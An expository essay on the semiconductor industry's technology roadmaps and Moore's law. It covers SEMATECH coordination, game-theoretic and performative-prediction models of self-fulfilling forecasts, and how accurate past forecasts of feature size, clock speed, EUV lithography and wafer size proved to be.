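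The companies limited their cooperation to research and development. When an economist at the symposium asked why they had not also coordinated their investment in factories, Scalise replied that manufacturing had been one of the ways they competed. The title page of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) states that the document is for technology assessment only, "without regard to any commercial considerations" about individual products or equipment. Kyu considers the lack of market analysis a weakness in a planning document, though it may also have helped keep the committees out of legal trouble.

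Flamm thinks the American law also mattered abroad, because the United States tended to lead in international antitrust enforcement. Foreign organisations that joined the roadmap were entering an arrangement that the most important regulator already tolerated. He knew of no other global high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated the pace of new manufacturing technology in such detail.

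### From three years to two

In 1992 SEMATECH, then headed by William Spencer, adopted a new long-range strategy. According to Flamm, the goal was to cut the time between nodes at its member companies from three years to two. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps still kept to three years. It is unclear how the two timetables fitted together, since Spencer described the roadmap as SEMATECH's strategic plan. Some of the firms that later "beat" the roadmap may simply have been SEMATECH members following its faster plan.

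The 250-nanometre node, due in 1998, came into production a year early. The 1997 roadmap treated this as the new pace rather than a one-off, and scheduled the 180-nanometre node two years after the 250-nanometre one instead of three.

When the economist Dale Jorgenson asked why the roadmap had underestimated the speed of progress, Doering said that firms had adopted the two-year cycle purely to compete, and that the roadmap may have encouraged them by putting "a stake in the ground" for people to try to pass. Every firm could see the roadmap's date, so a firm that met it could expect to arrive along with everyone else, and had to be early to get ahead.

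A chipmaker trying to beat the roadmap also needed its suppliers to be early, and they sold to its competitors too. Suppose one chipmaker persuades a toolmaker to deliver a 250-nanometre machine a year ahead of schedule. The toolmaker will want to sell the same machine to other chipmakers as soon as it can, so the first firm's lead may last only a few months. But the whole industry now has the node a year sooner, and the next roadmap starts from the new date. Firms can therefore speed up the schedule without any of them gaining much from it. The 1994 roadmap's forecast for 250 nanometres was in part what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, because it turned out wrong partly as a result of people reading it. In this case, progress was faster than forecast.

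Flamm gives more credit to coordination. He argues that firms could move faster only because the roadmap let them agree on the timing of many different technologies and concentrate research on the likely "showstoppers", the problems that could hold up everything else. He accepts that growing global competition also helped. As an official, he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, so he was not a neutral observer. His explanation is still compatible with Doering's, because competition gave each firm a reason to be early while coordination made it more likely that the necessary machines and materials would be ready. This also fits Schaller's (2001) view, in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, that the roadmap was one important element in a broader industrial arrangement.

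The dates do not fit this account neatly. The next table compares the planned dates with Kyu's dates for the processes used in leading microprocessors.

| Smallest feature | MicroTech 2000 | 1992 and 1994 roadmaps | Microprocessors, according to Kyu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1993 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 120 or 130 nm | 2000 | 2004 | July 2001 |

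By Kyu's dates, the 250-nanometre generation arrived on time and the speed-up began only with the next one. Kyu may differ from Flamm because the 1994 roadmap dated a generation by its first DRAM shipment, while Kyu's dates are for processors. Both agree that the industry was well ahead of the three-year schedule by the end of the decade. By 2001, processors were closer to the MicroTech 2000 timetable than to the roadmap that replaced it, although many in the industry had doubted that the MicroTech 2000 timetable was worth paying for.

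Doering thought two years was about as fast as the industry could go, because it could barely complete the research for a new generation in that time. New nodes were so expensive that people in the industry repeatedly called for a return to a three-year cycle to improve profits, and the roadmaps regularly scheduled one for later years. But no firm could safely slow down on its own, and Flamm reported in 2009 that these calls had mostly gone unanswered.

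## When publishing a forecast makes it come true

Suppliers used the roadmap's dates as targets, while chipmakers tried to beat them. Whether a published forecast comes true depends on which of these responses people make and on what they would have done without the forecast. Three small models with invented numbers illustrate this.

### Ten suppliers who need one another

Suppose a new node needs one product from each of ten suppliers. Each supplier must spend 1 to develop its product, and receives 3 if all ten deliver. If one fails to deliver, nobody can build the node, and every supplier that invested loses its money.

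Assume for now that a supplier that invests is sure to succeed. If it thinks the other nine will all deliver with probability *q*, it expects a profit of 3*q* − 1, so investing pays when *q* is above 1/3. That sounds undemanding, but it applies to the nine together. If each of them delivers independently with probability *p*, then *q* = *p*^9, and investing pays only if

*p* > (1/3)^(1/9) ≈ 0.885.

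If a new chip technology needs parts from ten suppliers, each might have to invest 1 unit of money and get back 3 only if all ten invest. A supplier that gives each of the others an independent 90 percent chance of investing expects to gain 0.16 units. At 85 percent, it expects to lose 0.31 units, so it stays out. The break-even chance is about 89 percent with ten suppliers and about 94 percent with twenty, so a technology with more separate parts requires more confidence in each supplier.

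"All invest" and "none invest" are both equilibria, meaning no supplier can do better by changing its own decision alone. If all ten invest, each makes 2, and a supplier that dropped out would make nothing. If none invest, each makes nothing, and a supplier that invested alone would lose 1. The technology and the available money are the same in both cases.

A public schedule can determine whether suppliers all invest or all hold back. If a roadmap schedules a node for 1998 and each supplier believes the others will act on it, each does best by investing, and the node arrives in 1998. If the committee had announced that there would be no node in 1998, that forecast could also have come true. The committee doesn't need to pay or threaten anyone, but every supplier must know that the others have seen the date, so one public document would work better than ten private letters.

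The schedule also has to be credible. Suppliers that have seen several earlier dates slip may well give one another only an 80 percent chance of following the schedule, and then none of them invests. In other cases the suppliers would have invested without any announcement. Moore recalled that nearly all the chipmakers were already heading in the same direction, which suggests that at least some of what the roadmap scheduled would have been funded anyway.

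### A race between two firms

Suppose two competing chipmakers can each develop their next generation of chips slowly or quickly. The table gives one firm's profit, and the other firm faces the same choice.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm goes slow | 10 | 2 |
| Firm goes fast | 12 | 6 |

Each firm earns more by going fast, whether its rival is slow (12 rather than 10) or fast (6 rather than 2). Both therefore go fast and make 6 each, although they would have made 10 each if both had gone slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A forecast of rapid progress would be correct here, but it would not cause the rapid progress or the lower profits, because both firms would have gone fast without it. An announcement of a slower pace would fail, as the chip industry's calls for a three-year cycle did.

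A change to one number makes expectations matter. Suppose a firm that goes fast alone makes only 9, perhaps because few customers are ready for its new chip. Slow is now the best reply to slow, and fast the best reply to fast. If a firm thinks its rival will go fast with probability *r*, going fast pays when

6*r* + 9(1 − *r*) > 2*r* + 10(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 0.2.

Two firms that expect each other to go slow will both go slow and make 10 each. If a forecast persuades each firm that its rival has more than a one-in-five chance of going fast, both will go fast and make 6 each. This forecast is self-fulfilling, and it leaves both firms worse off.

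Flamm's description of the industry before the roadmap fits this second version better. He writes that companies kept to the Moore's law timetable because they believed all their competitors would, not because it necessarily maximised their profits. If going fast had been the best choice whatever their competitors did, what they believed about those competitors would not have mattered. Neither version includes the customers, who get better chips sooner and may gain more than the firms lose.

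### A forecast that pulls the outcome towards it

Firms often give a forecast some weight without following it completely. Let *x* be the interval between nodes if nobody publishes a forecast, *f* the published interval, and *b* the weight that the industry gives to it. The actual interval is

*y* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *bf*.

With *x* = 3 years, *f* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, the result is 2.5 years. A critic who checked only the forecast's accuracy would call it a failure because it is wrong by six months, but it has also brought the next node forward by six months.

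The size of the error follows from the same equation:

*y* − *f* = (1 − *b*)(*x* − *f*).

The forecast error is zero only if *f* = *x* or *b* = 1. If the industry follows the forecast fully, any interval the forecaster names comes true. If it gives the forecast less than full weight, the only accurate forecast is the interval that would have happened anyway. A forecaster who publishes each result as the next forecast will drift back to that interval. For example, 2 produces 2.5, 2.5 produces 2.75, and 2.75 produces 2.875, approaching 3.

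So under this rule, a forecast can be both accurate and influential only with full compliance. This result doesn't apply to the ten suppliers because they might have ended up in either equilibrium without an announcement, so their case has no single *x*.

Firms might also try to beat the forecast by half a year, so that *y* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *b*(*f* − 0.5). With *b* still at 0.5, a forecast of 3 years now produces an interval of 2.75 years, and a forecast of 2.75 produces 2.625. The accurate forecast is 2.5, because firms that read it aim for 2 and whatever holds them to the old pace brings them back to 2.5. If *b* is two thirds, the accurate forecast is 2 years. This is one possible account of how a committee that kept updating its roadmap could have ended up with two-year intervals, correctly forecasting a pace that its earlier forecasts had helped to create.

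### Can a public prediction be correct?

Economists worried about this problem long before the chip industry had roadmaps. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative published forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Similarly, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

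Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can attract voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, without sudden jumps.

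Let *R*(*f*) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast *f*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So as *f* rises from 0 to 1, the outcome starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If the outcome never jumps, there must be some *f* for which *R*(*f*) = *f*, and that forecast is correct after publication.

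For example, suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point a forecast puts her above 50, because some of her supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60 would give her 55 percent, and a forecast of 55 would give her 57.5. The correct forecast is about 56.7, because publishing it lowers her vote by about 3.3 points, to 56.7. So a forecast can be accurate even when the response to it is self-defeating, as long as the forecaster allows for that response.

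This answers Morgenstern's objection in principle, but the proof shows only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find it. Finding it requires knowing how people will respond. There may also be several correct forecasts. For the ten suppliers, "the node will arrive" and "the node will not arrive" are both correct if published and believed, and the proof gives no reason to choose the first over the second. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, a 2023 article on self-reference in economics, links this idea to the "sunspot" models of the 1980s, in which an event with no economic importance of its own affects the economy because people expect it to.

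Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports the view that real social responses are so rarely continuous that the result hardly ever applies. The objection has some force for chips, because a supplier either starts a development programme or doesn't, and when only a few firms matter, one decision can move the date by a year. In a large electorate, by contrast, people change their minds at different points, so the total moves smoothly. A separate difficulty is that in Jordan's model of a market under uncertainty (*On the predictability of economic events*, 1980), a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

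*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) handles the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In one example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50 percent and a very slightly higher figure is right on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find such predictions efficiently, however the outcomes respond to the forecast, as long as the outcomes are bounded.

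The forecasts in his example are also useless. Each one is 50 percent, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting a fair coin toss. If the forecaster published 0 instead, the forecast would be slightly wrong, because the event would have a 1 percent chance of happening. But publishing it would make the outcome almost certain and reduce the average squared error to 0.01.

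### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the standard theory. Ordinary machine learning looks for the settings θ (the adjustable numbers in a model) that give the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. In their version the data depend on θ, because people act on the predictions. If *D*(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(*z*; θ) is the loss, or penalty for error, on a case *z*, the quantity to minimise is

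PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

"Performative Prediction" defines a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that its own forecasts produce. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the first model's forecasts produce. The forecaster can check for stability by collecting new data and retraining, but finding the optimum requires knowing what would have happened after forecasts that nobody published.

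They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50 percent heads, the true chance of heads is 60 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 percentage points. The table compares three forecasts.

| Forecast of heads | True chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| 62.5% (stable) | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
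| 66.7% (optimal) | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal one exaggerates by more than three points but has lower error, because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as distinct from learning, which reduces error by fitting the world as it is. Judging forecasters only by their errors gives them a reason to steer, and the more predictable outcome may be one that nobody wants.

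Forecasters usually respond to errors by retraining on recent data, which in the coin example gives 60, 62, 62.4, 62.48 and so on towards 62.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β measures how much the slope of the loss shifts when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks when the condition holds. The proof also requires a smooth, strongly convex loss (shaped like a bowl with no flat bottom), and retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold.

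In the model of intervals between nodes, with squared error as the loss, the condition is that *b* is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the forecasts can diverge. With *b* = 1.2, a forecast of 2 years produces 1.8, then 1.56, then 1.27, as the industry overshoots each new target. At *b* = −1, where firms do the opposite of what the forecast suggests, the sequence alternates between 2 and 4 indefinitely.

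A sudden jump in how people respond to a forecast can prevent it from stabilizing. Suppose manufacturers build new factories whenever the published chance of a chip shortage is one half or more, and a shortage occurs only if they don't build. If the forecaster publishes 1, they build and there is no shortage, so the next forecast is 0. Then nobody builds, a shortage occurs, and the forecast goes back to 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern to show that a stable point may not exist.

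Updating forecasts more slowly sometimes helps. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes methods that penalise large changes between successive versions of a model. In the sequence 2, 4, 2, 4, a forecaster who published the average of the last forecast and the last outcome would reach the correct figure of 3 immediately.

But a stable forecast is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak and the loss is strongly convex and changes only gradually with the data. With stronger feedback, according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining can converge on the model with the highest performative risk. The forecaster would not see this in the data, because no other model does better than a stable one on the data it produces.

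### Why accuracy does not reveal influence

The feedback model can produce the same accurate forecast with or without any influence, and it can also produce influential forecasts that miss.

| Response to the forecast | Interval without a forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms ignore it | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Firms comply fully | 3 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Firms give it half weight | 3 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
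| Firms give half weight to beating it by six months | 3 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

A historian can observe only the last two columns, which are identical in the first two rows even though the forecast had no effect in one row and saved a year in the other.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited. They die earlier than before, and the model becomes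 even better at separating those who survive from those who don't.

They also proved, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that if a model's predicted probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, using it has changed nothing. This corresponds to publishing *f* = *x*.

A longer record of accurate forecasts would not show whether the forecasts influenced the outcome. Suppose a roadmap committee always publishes its best estimate of *x*, the outcome if the forecast had no influence. If *b* is the weight of the forecast's influence, the outcome is (1 − *b*)*x* + *bx* = *x*, whatever the value of *b*. Perfect forecasts are therefore equally consistent with an industry that ignored the committee and one that obeyed it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a general version of this result.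 If a forecast is completely determined by facts that also affect the outcome, an observer can't in general separate the forecast's influence from that of the facts.

They also found three situations in which an observer can separate a forecast's effect from that of the underlying facts. The first is when forecasts are partly random. If a committee added a year to half of its forecasts, chosen by lot, the average difference in outcomes would be *b* years. Rounding can also help separate the two effects. Technologies with natural intervals of 2.49 and 2.51 years are almost identical, but a committee that publishes whole years will forecast 2 for one and 3 for the other. With *b* = 0.5, they would arrive after about 2.25 and 2.75 years, and nearly all of that gap comes from the forecasts. The third situation is when a complicated model's predictions vary in ways that the underlying facts can't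 explain, and the outcomes vary with them. All three require many comparable cases with recorded forecasts. The chip industry had one roadmap at a time, so evidence of its influence has to come from elsewhere, such as what suppliers spent and when.

### What belief cannot supply

The ten suppliers could rely on a schedule because each was sure to succeed if it invested. Suppose instead that each has only a chance *s* of making its product work. If all ten invest, each expects to gain 3*s*^10 − 1, which is positive only if *s* is above about 0.896. Below that, "all invest" is no longer an equilibrium, and suppliers who invest anyway because they believe the schedule will lose money on average. If one of the ten products is physically impossible, *s* is zero for that supplier, and if all ten believe the schedule and invest, they lose 10 in total.

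Belief in a forecast can still help indirectly by attracting money and researchers to a problem, which may raise *s* and, if a solution exists, may lead researchers to it sooner. The feedback model needs a lower limit for the same reason. If engineers need at least two years to complete the research for a node, as Doering thought, an industry that complies fully with an 18-month forecast will still take two years.

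Processor speeds ran into a limit of this kind in 2003 and 2004. According to Flamm, microprocessors hit a "brick wall" because of their power use and heat, and their speeds rose more slowly afterwards. New nodes kept arriving and transistors kept getting cheaper, so manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. These transistors were harder to use because programmers had to divide a single task among processors working in parallel.

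## How accurate the forecasts were

Whether Moore's law held depends on what people measured, which version of the law they used, and which chips they included. For example, processor speeds fell below their trend in 2003 and 2004 while transistor counts kept rising. All three criteria changed over the years, and those changes explain a good part of the law's reputation for accuracy.

### Moore's own two forecasts

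The 1965 forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 was quite accurate for a line drawn through a handful of points from one company. The 16K memory chip of 1976 stored each bit with one transistor and one capacitor, so it had about 33,000 components plus its control circuits. That is roughly half the forecast number, a year late. Starting from 64 components in 1965, the count doubled nine times in eleven years, or about every 15 months instead of every 12.

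By 1975 Moore could do more than extend a line, because he had worked out where the growth came from. Chips had become bigger and components smaller. Engineers had also become better at using the space, for example by getting rid of the structures that isolated components from each other, and Moore called this contribution "cleverness". It accounted for nearly half of the progress, which he rounded to half. On a logarithmic scale, that is five of the ten doublings since 1965:

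2^10 = 2^5 (bigger chips and smaller components) × 2^5 (cleverness).

Moore expected gains from circuit and device cleverness to run out with Intel's charge-coupled memories, which left almost no space on the chip to save. Without those gains, five doublings would take ten years, which gave him the two-year doubling time.

Moore had expected charge-coupled memories to deliver the last big saving in space from clever design. They failed and no other design delivered that saving, so the gains from clever design ended sooner than he expected and for a different reason. The two-year rate still proved right, because it required only that chips kept growing and components kept shrinking at the old pace, and that clever design stopped adding much.

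Moore's timing was wrong because he expected the old rate to last another five years. Doubling every year for five years multiplies the number of components by 32, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 5.7. His forecast for 1980 was therefore up to 5.7 times too high, and the error carried over into his forecasts for later years. "I knew too much," Moore wrote of this mistake. Inside knowledge had helped him in 1965, when the last point on his graph was a Fairchild device that customers could not yet buy. The last point on his 1975 graph was one of the charge-coupled memories.

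Moore announced the slower rate before chips visibly slowed down, so the revision looked like foresight rather than a correction. People then remembered the two forecasts as a single law. If he had kept the 1965 rate, his forecast for 1985 would have been 32 times too high, even if his forecast for 1975 had been exactly right.

### Which chips went on the graph

Moore also chose which chips to plot, and his graph has a gap from 1965 to 1968 because he left out chips that fell short of what was possible. This suited his purpose, which was to show what firms could make most cheaply. But it means the graph can't show whether the industry kept to the trend line, which it apparently failed to do for three of the first ten years.

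In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reused Moore's graph in articles for Science and Scientific American. Moore had labelled the points as "complex" integrated circuits. Noyce's label in Science gave only circuit complexity and the date of introduction, so readers could easily have mistaken the points for a representative sample of the chips on sale and concluded that complexity had grown without a break for almost twenty years. The public was just becoming interested in microchips, and other writers copied Noyce's graphs widely. Noyce's version, rather than Moore's, probably persuaded people outside the industry that the law was exact, although this would be hard to prove.

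By the early 1980s, people in the industry applied the law mainly to DRAM, because memory packed transistors more densely than any other kind of chip and used the newest manufacturing technology. According to Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, who published excerpts from the 2001 roadmap, processor technology developed more slowly than memory technology until the early 1990s. Processors would have fallen below the law's trend line, and for a while people left them out.

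When processors became too important to ignore, people often judged them by speed rather than by transistor count. Intel's 486 processor went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991. This doubling in two years matched the speed version of the law, but the number of transistors, which Moore's version forecasts, had not changed.

The 2001 international roadmap, from the Semiconductor Industry Association and its partners, contained more than one version of Moore's law. The introduction defined it as a doubling of components every 18 months, while the glossary gave 18 months to two years. The tables showed transistors per processor doubling only every three years after 2001, and the roadmap described the number of functions per chip as "still growing exponentially". With so many rates, it is hard to say what would have counted as a failed forecast.

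Memory chips allow a more careful check, because they changed so little in design. For 43 DRAM chips from five generations, introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the best-fitting exponential curve has transistor density doubling about every 26 months. It explains 76 percent of the variation in density between the chips. Twenty-six months looks like a clear miss for anyone who believed in 18, but density is transistors per square millimetre, and Moore's law is about transistors per chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the historical growth of DRAM at 59 percent more bits a year on chips that were 12 percent larger. Density therefore grew by

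1.59 / 1.12 ≈ 1.42,

or 42 percent a year, which means it doubled about every two years. So the 26-month figure is only a little slower than the 18-month version implies, once the growth in chip size is taken out. The good fit is less impressive than it sounds, though. Almost any quantity that rises steadily for fifteen years will lie near some exponential curve, and here the rate came from the data afterwards.

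Defenders of the law can reply that all its versions describe exponential growth, and that growth was in fact exponential. In 2016 Nvidia's P100 graphics chip had 15 billion transistors, up from 64 components in 1965. That is almost 28 doublings in 51 years, or one every 22 months. Someone who had followed Moore's two forecasts in turn, doubling every year until 1980 and every two years afterwards, would have predicted about 550 billion. That is 37 times the actual number, but the number of components had grown more than 200 million times. At the two-year rate, the forecast would have reached 15 billion about ten years early, and roughly half of that error comes from Moore continuing the yearly doubling for five extra years.

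Steady exponential growth was not inevitable either. In the same 1975 speech, Moore said that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep doing so. Extended to 2000, that trend gives a wafer 57 inches across, while actual wafers were about 12 inches across.

The revisions therefore show that no single law predicted the rate of progress for fifty years, though they are consistent with the weaker claim that complexity would keep doubling every one to two years or so. Remembering only Moore's forecast also reflects some hindsight. Of the forecasts from the 1964 panel, Moore had thought Knowles's 250,000 gates on a wafer ridiculous, but the industry achieved it. He had thought Haggerty's 750 million gates a year perceptive, and it turned out to be far too low.

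### The roadmaps against the outcomes

The roadmap committees gave numbers and dates, which makes their forecasts easier to score. They revised the forecasts every few years, so the fair test is to compare a figure from one edition with what happened long afterwards. The 1992 forecasts below come from the table that Spencer and Seidel reproduce. The 2001 forecasts come from that year's roadmap, except for the lithography date, which Robert Doering of Texas Instruments gave in a talk the same year.

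| Quantity | Forecast from | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature in 2001 | 1992 | 180 nm | about 130 nm |
| Transistors per mm² in 2016 | 2001 | 28.5 million | 24.6 million (Nvidia's P100) |
| Processor clock frequency in 2016 | 2001 | 28.8 GHz | about 4 to 5 GHz |
| First commercial extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 2001 | 2008 or earlier | in volume production from about 2018 |
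| Wafers of 450 mm in volume production | 2001 | 2013 | abandoned; still 300 mm in 2016 |

The density forecast was remarkably accurate. It predicted that density would grow 32-fold over fifteen years, and it was only about 16 percent too high. The comparison is rough because the forecast was for processors and the P100 is a graphics chip, but a closer match would be unlikely to change the result much.

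The 1992 committee was too cautious about feature size and much too optimistic about chip size. It forecast processors of 1,250 square millimetres and DRAM chips of 1,000 by 2007. By 1999 a lithography machine could print at most 800 square millimetres in one exposure, and the 2001 committee wanted to cut this to 572 because printing large areas was becoming so expensive. The P100, a very large chip for 2016, measured 610. The 1992 committee had expected manufacturers to get many of their extra transistors by making chips bigger, but they got more of them by shrinking the features instead. These two errors partly cancel out in the number of transistors per chip, which is one reason that number looks more predictable than the factors that determine it.

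The 1992 table gave a range of 200 to 400 millimetres for wafer size from 2001 onwards, which was too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

*Looking to the Future* (2024), a repost of a 2016 article, makes a similar comparison and judges that the first roadmap predicted feature sizes would shrink more slowly than they did. It also points out that the roadmap's table did not cover the move of memory controllers and other supporting circuits from separate chips onto the processor, a change the table would have missed even if every row had been right.

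A forecast that was also meant as a target is harder to mark as wrong. The 2001 committee wrote its roadmap "in the spirit of a challenge", and asked what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. It warned that treating every number as certain to come true "would be a serious mistake". By that standard, some of the misses are targets that nobody reached. But companies planned products around these numbers, and a number that was wrong by a factor of six was no better for them because it was meant as a target.

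### Clock frequency

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps. For a while the roadmap's clock forecasts were good. In 2001 Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that manufacturers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 edition gave for that year. The 2001 edition started lower but climbed much faster:

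| Year | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock forecast (GHz) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 130 | 160 | 190 | 218 | 251 | 288 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for 2004 was nearly right, as Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz that year. Then clocks almost stopped.

The cause was heat. A chip's power depends on how many gates it has, how much energy each uses when it switches, and how often they switch. Under Dennard's scaling rules, shrinking everything by a factor of 1.4, including the voltage, cuts the energy per switch to about 36% of what it was. That offsets the increase in power from having twice as many gates and switching them 1.4 times as fast. The offset is no longer enough if designers raise the clock speed faster than the transistors improve, or if the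 voltage stops falling.

| Change over one generation | Gates | Energy per switch | Clock | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls, clock keeps pace with transistors | ×2 | ×0.36 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Voltage falls, clock doubles | ×2 | ×0.36 | ×2 | ×1.4 |
| Voltage stays the same, clock keeps pace with transistors | ×2 | ×0.71 | ×1.4 | ×2 |

Until about 2000, clock speeds doubled with every chip generation. Faster transistors accounted for about half of that increase on a logarithmic scale, and designers got the rest by splitting each instruction into smaller steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies the extra speed gained this way as the main source of the power problem, which grew worse when manufacturers found it difficult to lower the voltage any further. The report puts the limit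 for cooling a chip with air at about 130 watts.

The roadmap's figure for 2001 was already 130 watts, so its clock forecast relied on better cooling and on voltage falling by almost two thirds. The energy per switch depends on the square of the voltage, so if the voltage had stopped falling at 1 volt, the 2016 chip would have needed (1.0/0.4)² = 6.25 times the forecast power, or 1,800 watts.

The 2001 committee expected one source of growth to end within a few years, as designers ran out of ways to split instructions, so its forecast slows down after 2005. Moore had reasoned the same way in 1975, when he separated the sources of growth and dropped the one that was running out. The committee's reasoning failed because its remaining source, faster transistors, was no use without a way to remove the heat.

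The industry had also just made unusually fast progress, and the committee may have given it too much weight. Semiconductor Digest noted that the 1999 roadmap expected transistor gates 25 nanometres long in about 2013, and the 2001 edition brought them forward to 2007. Rusu (2001), an engineer at Intel, presented a more cautious clock forecast from the roadmap, in which signals that cross the whole chip reached only 2.7 GHz in 2008. This measures something slightly different from the fastest local clock, but it was much closer to the speeds of ordinary processors in 2008.

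The committee did not add the power limit to its reasons and rewrite the forecast until 2007, three or four years after speeds had levelled off. The new forecast started at 4.7 GHz and grew by about 8 percent a year, reaching 9.4 GHz in 2016, still about twice the real figure. According to Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap*, the committee kept its target of making transistors 17 percent faster every year, so it now expected transistor speed to grow about twice as fast as clock speed.

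### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

For decades, experts predicted the end of ordinary optical lithography too early. Doering recalled in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) that when he joined Texas Instruments, features measured about 2 microns (2,000 nanometres) and engineers thought optical methods would stop working at about 1 micron. By 2001 the industry was using them at about a tenth of a micron. The lithography group at SEMATECH's planning workshops in 1987 and 1988 listed X-rays as an option for 350-nanometre chips. The industry decided only in 1994 to extend its existing optical machines to that size, and 350-nanometre processors were on sale in 1995.

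Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was meant to be the real successor to optical lithography. Its light has a wavelength of about 13 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best optical machines, so it can print much finer patterns. Doering expected a commercial system by 2008 or earlier and thought it could take the industry to the end of the roadmap in 2016. Chipmakers did not use EUV in volume production until about 2018.

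Moore's description of the technology in 2006 shows why it was so difficult. No material is fully transparent at 13 nanometres, so the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses, and the mirrors are poor reflectors. He mentioned a design with more than thirty reflections, each returning 60 or 70 percent of the light. Even at 70 percent, the share that reaches the wafer is

0.7^30 ≈ 0.00002,

or about one part in 44,000. A chipmaker has to expose many wafers an hour to make money, so the machine needs an extremely bright source to make up for the loss.

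The ten-year delay to EUV had surprisingly little effect on the accuracy of the forecasts of feature size and density, because engineers kept improving optical lithography. By 2016 manufacturers had reached the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes without EUV, although the substitutes were often more expensive. The node names exaggerate how small the features were, but the density on the P100 was real. The committees were therefore much better at predicting what the industry would achieve than how it would do so.

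### The 450-millimetre wafer

Chipmakers needed toolmakers' cooperation to move to larger wafers. The 2001 roadmap forecast that volume production would move from 300 to 450 millimetre wafers by 2013. In 2006, Moore still called 450 millimetres "our next wafer size", but the industry abandoned the move in the mid-2010s.

A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, the same gain as in the previous change from 200 to 300. Growing and handling such large discs would have been hard, but engineers had solved similar problems several times, and the economics were worse. If a 450-millimetre machine processed as many wafers an hour as a 300-millimetre one, a chipmaker with 100 machines could make the same number of chips with about 44. The toolmaker would have to charge 2.25 times as much for each machine to keep its revenue, and at that price the chipmaker would save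 nothing on machines. At any lower price, the toolmaker would have paid to develop a product that shrank its market, unless cheaper chips created enough new demand. Lithography would have gained least, because the machine prints one small area of the wafer at a time, so a larger wafer takes longer.

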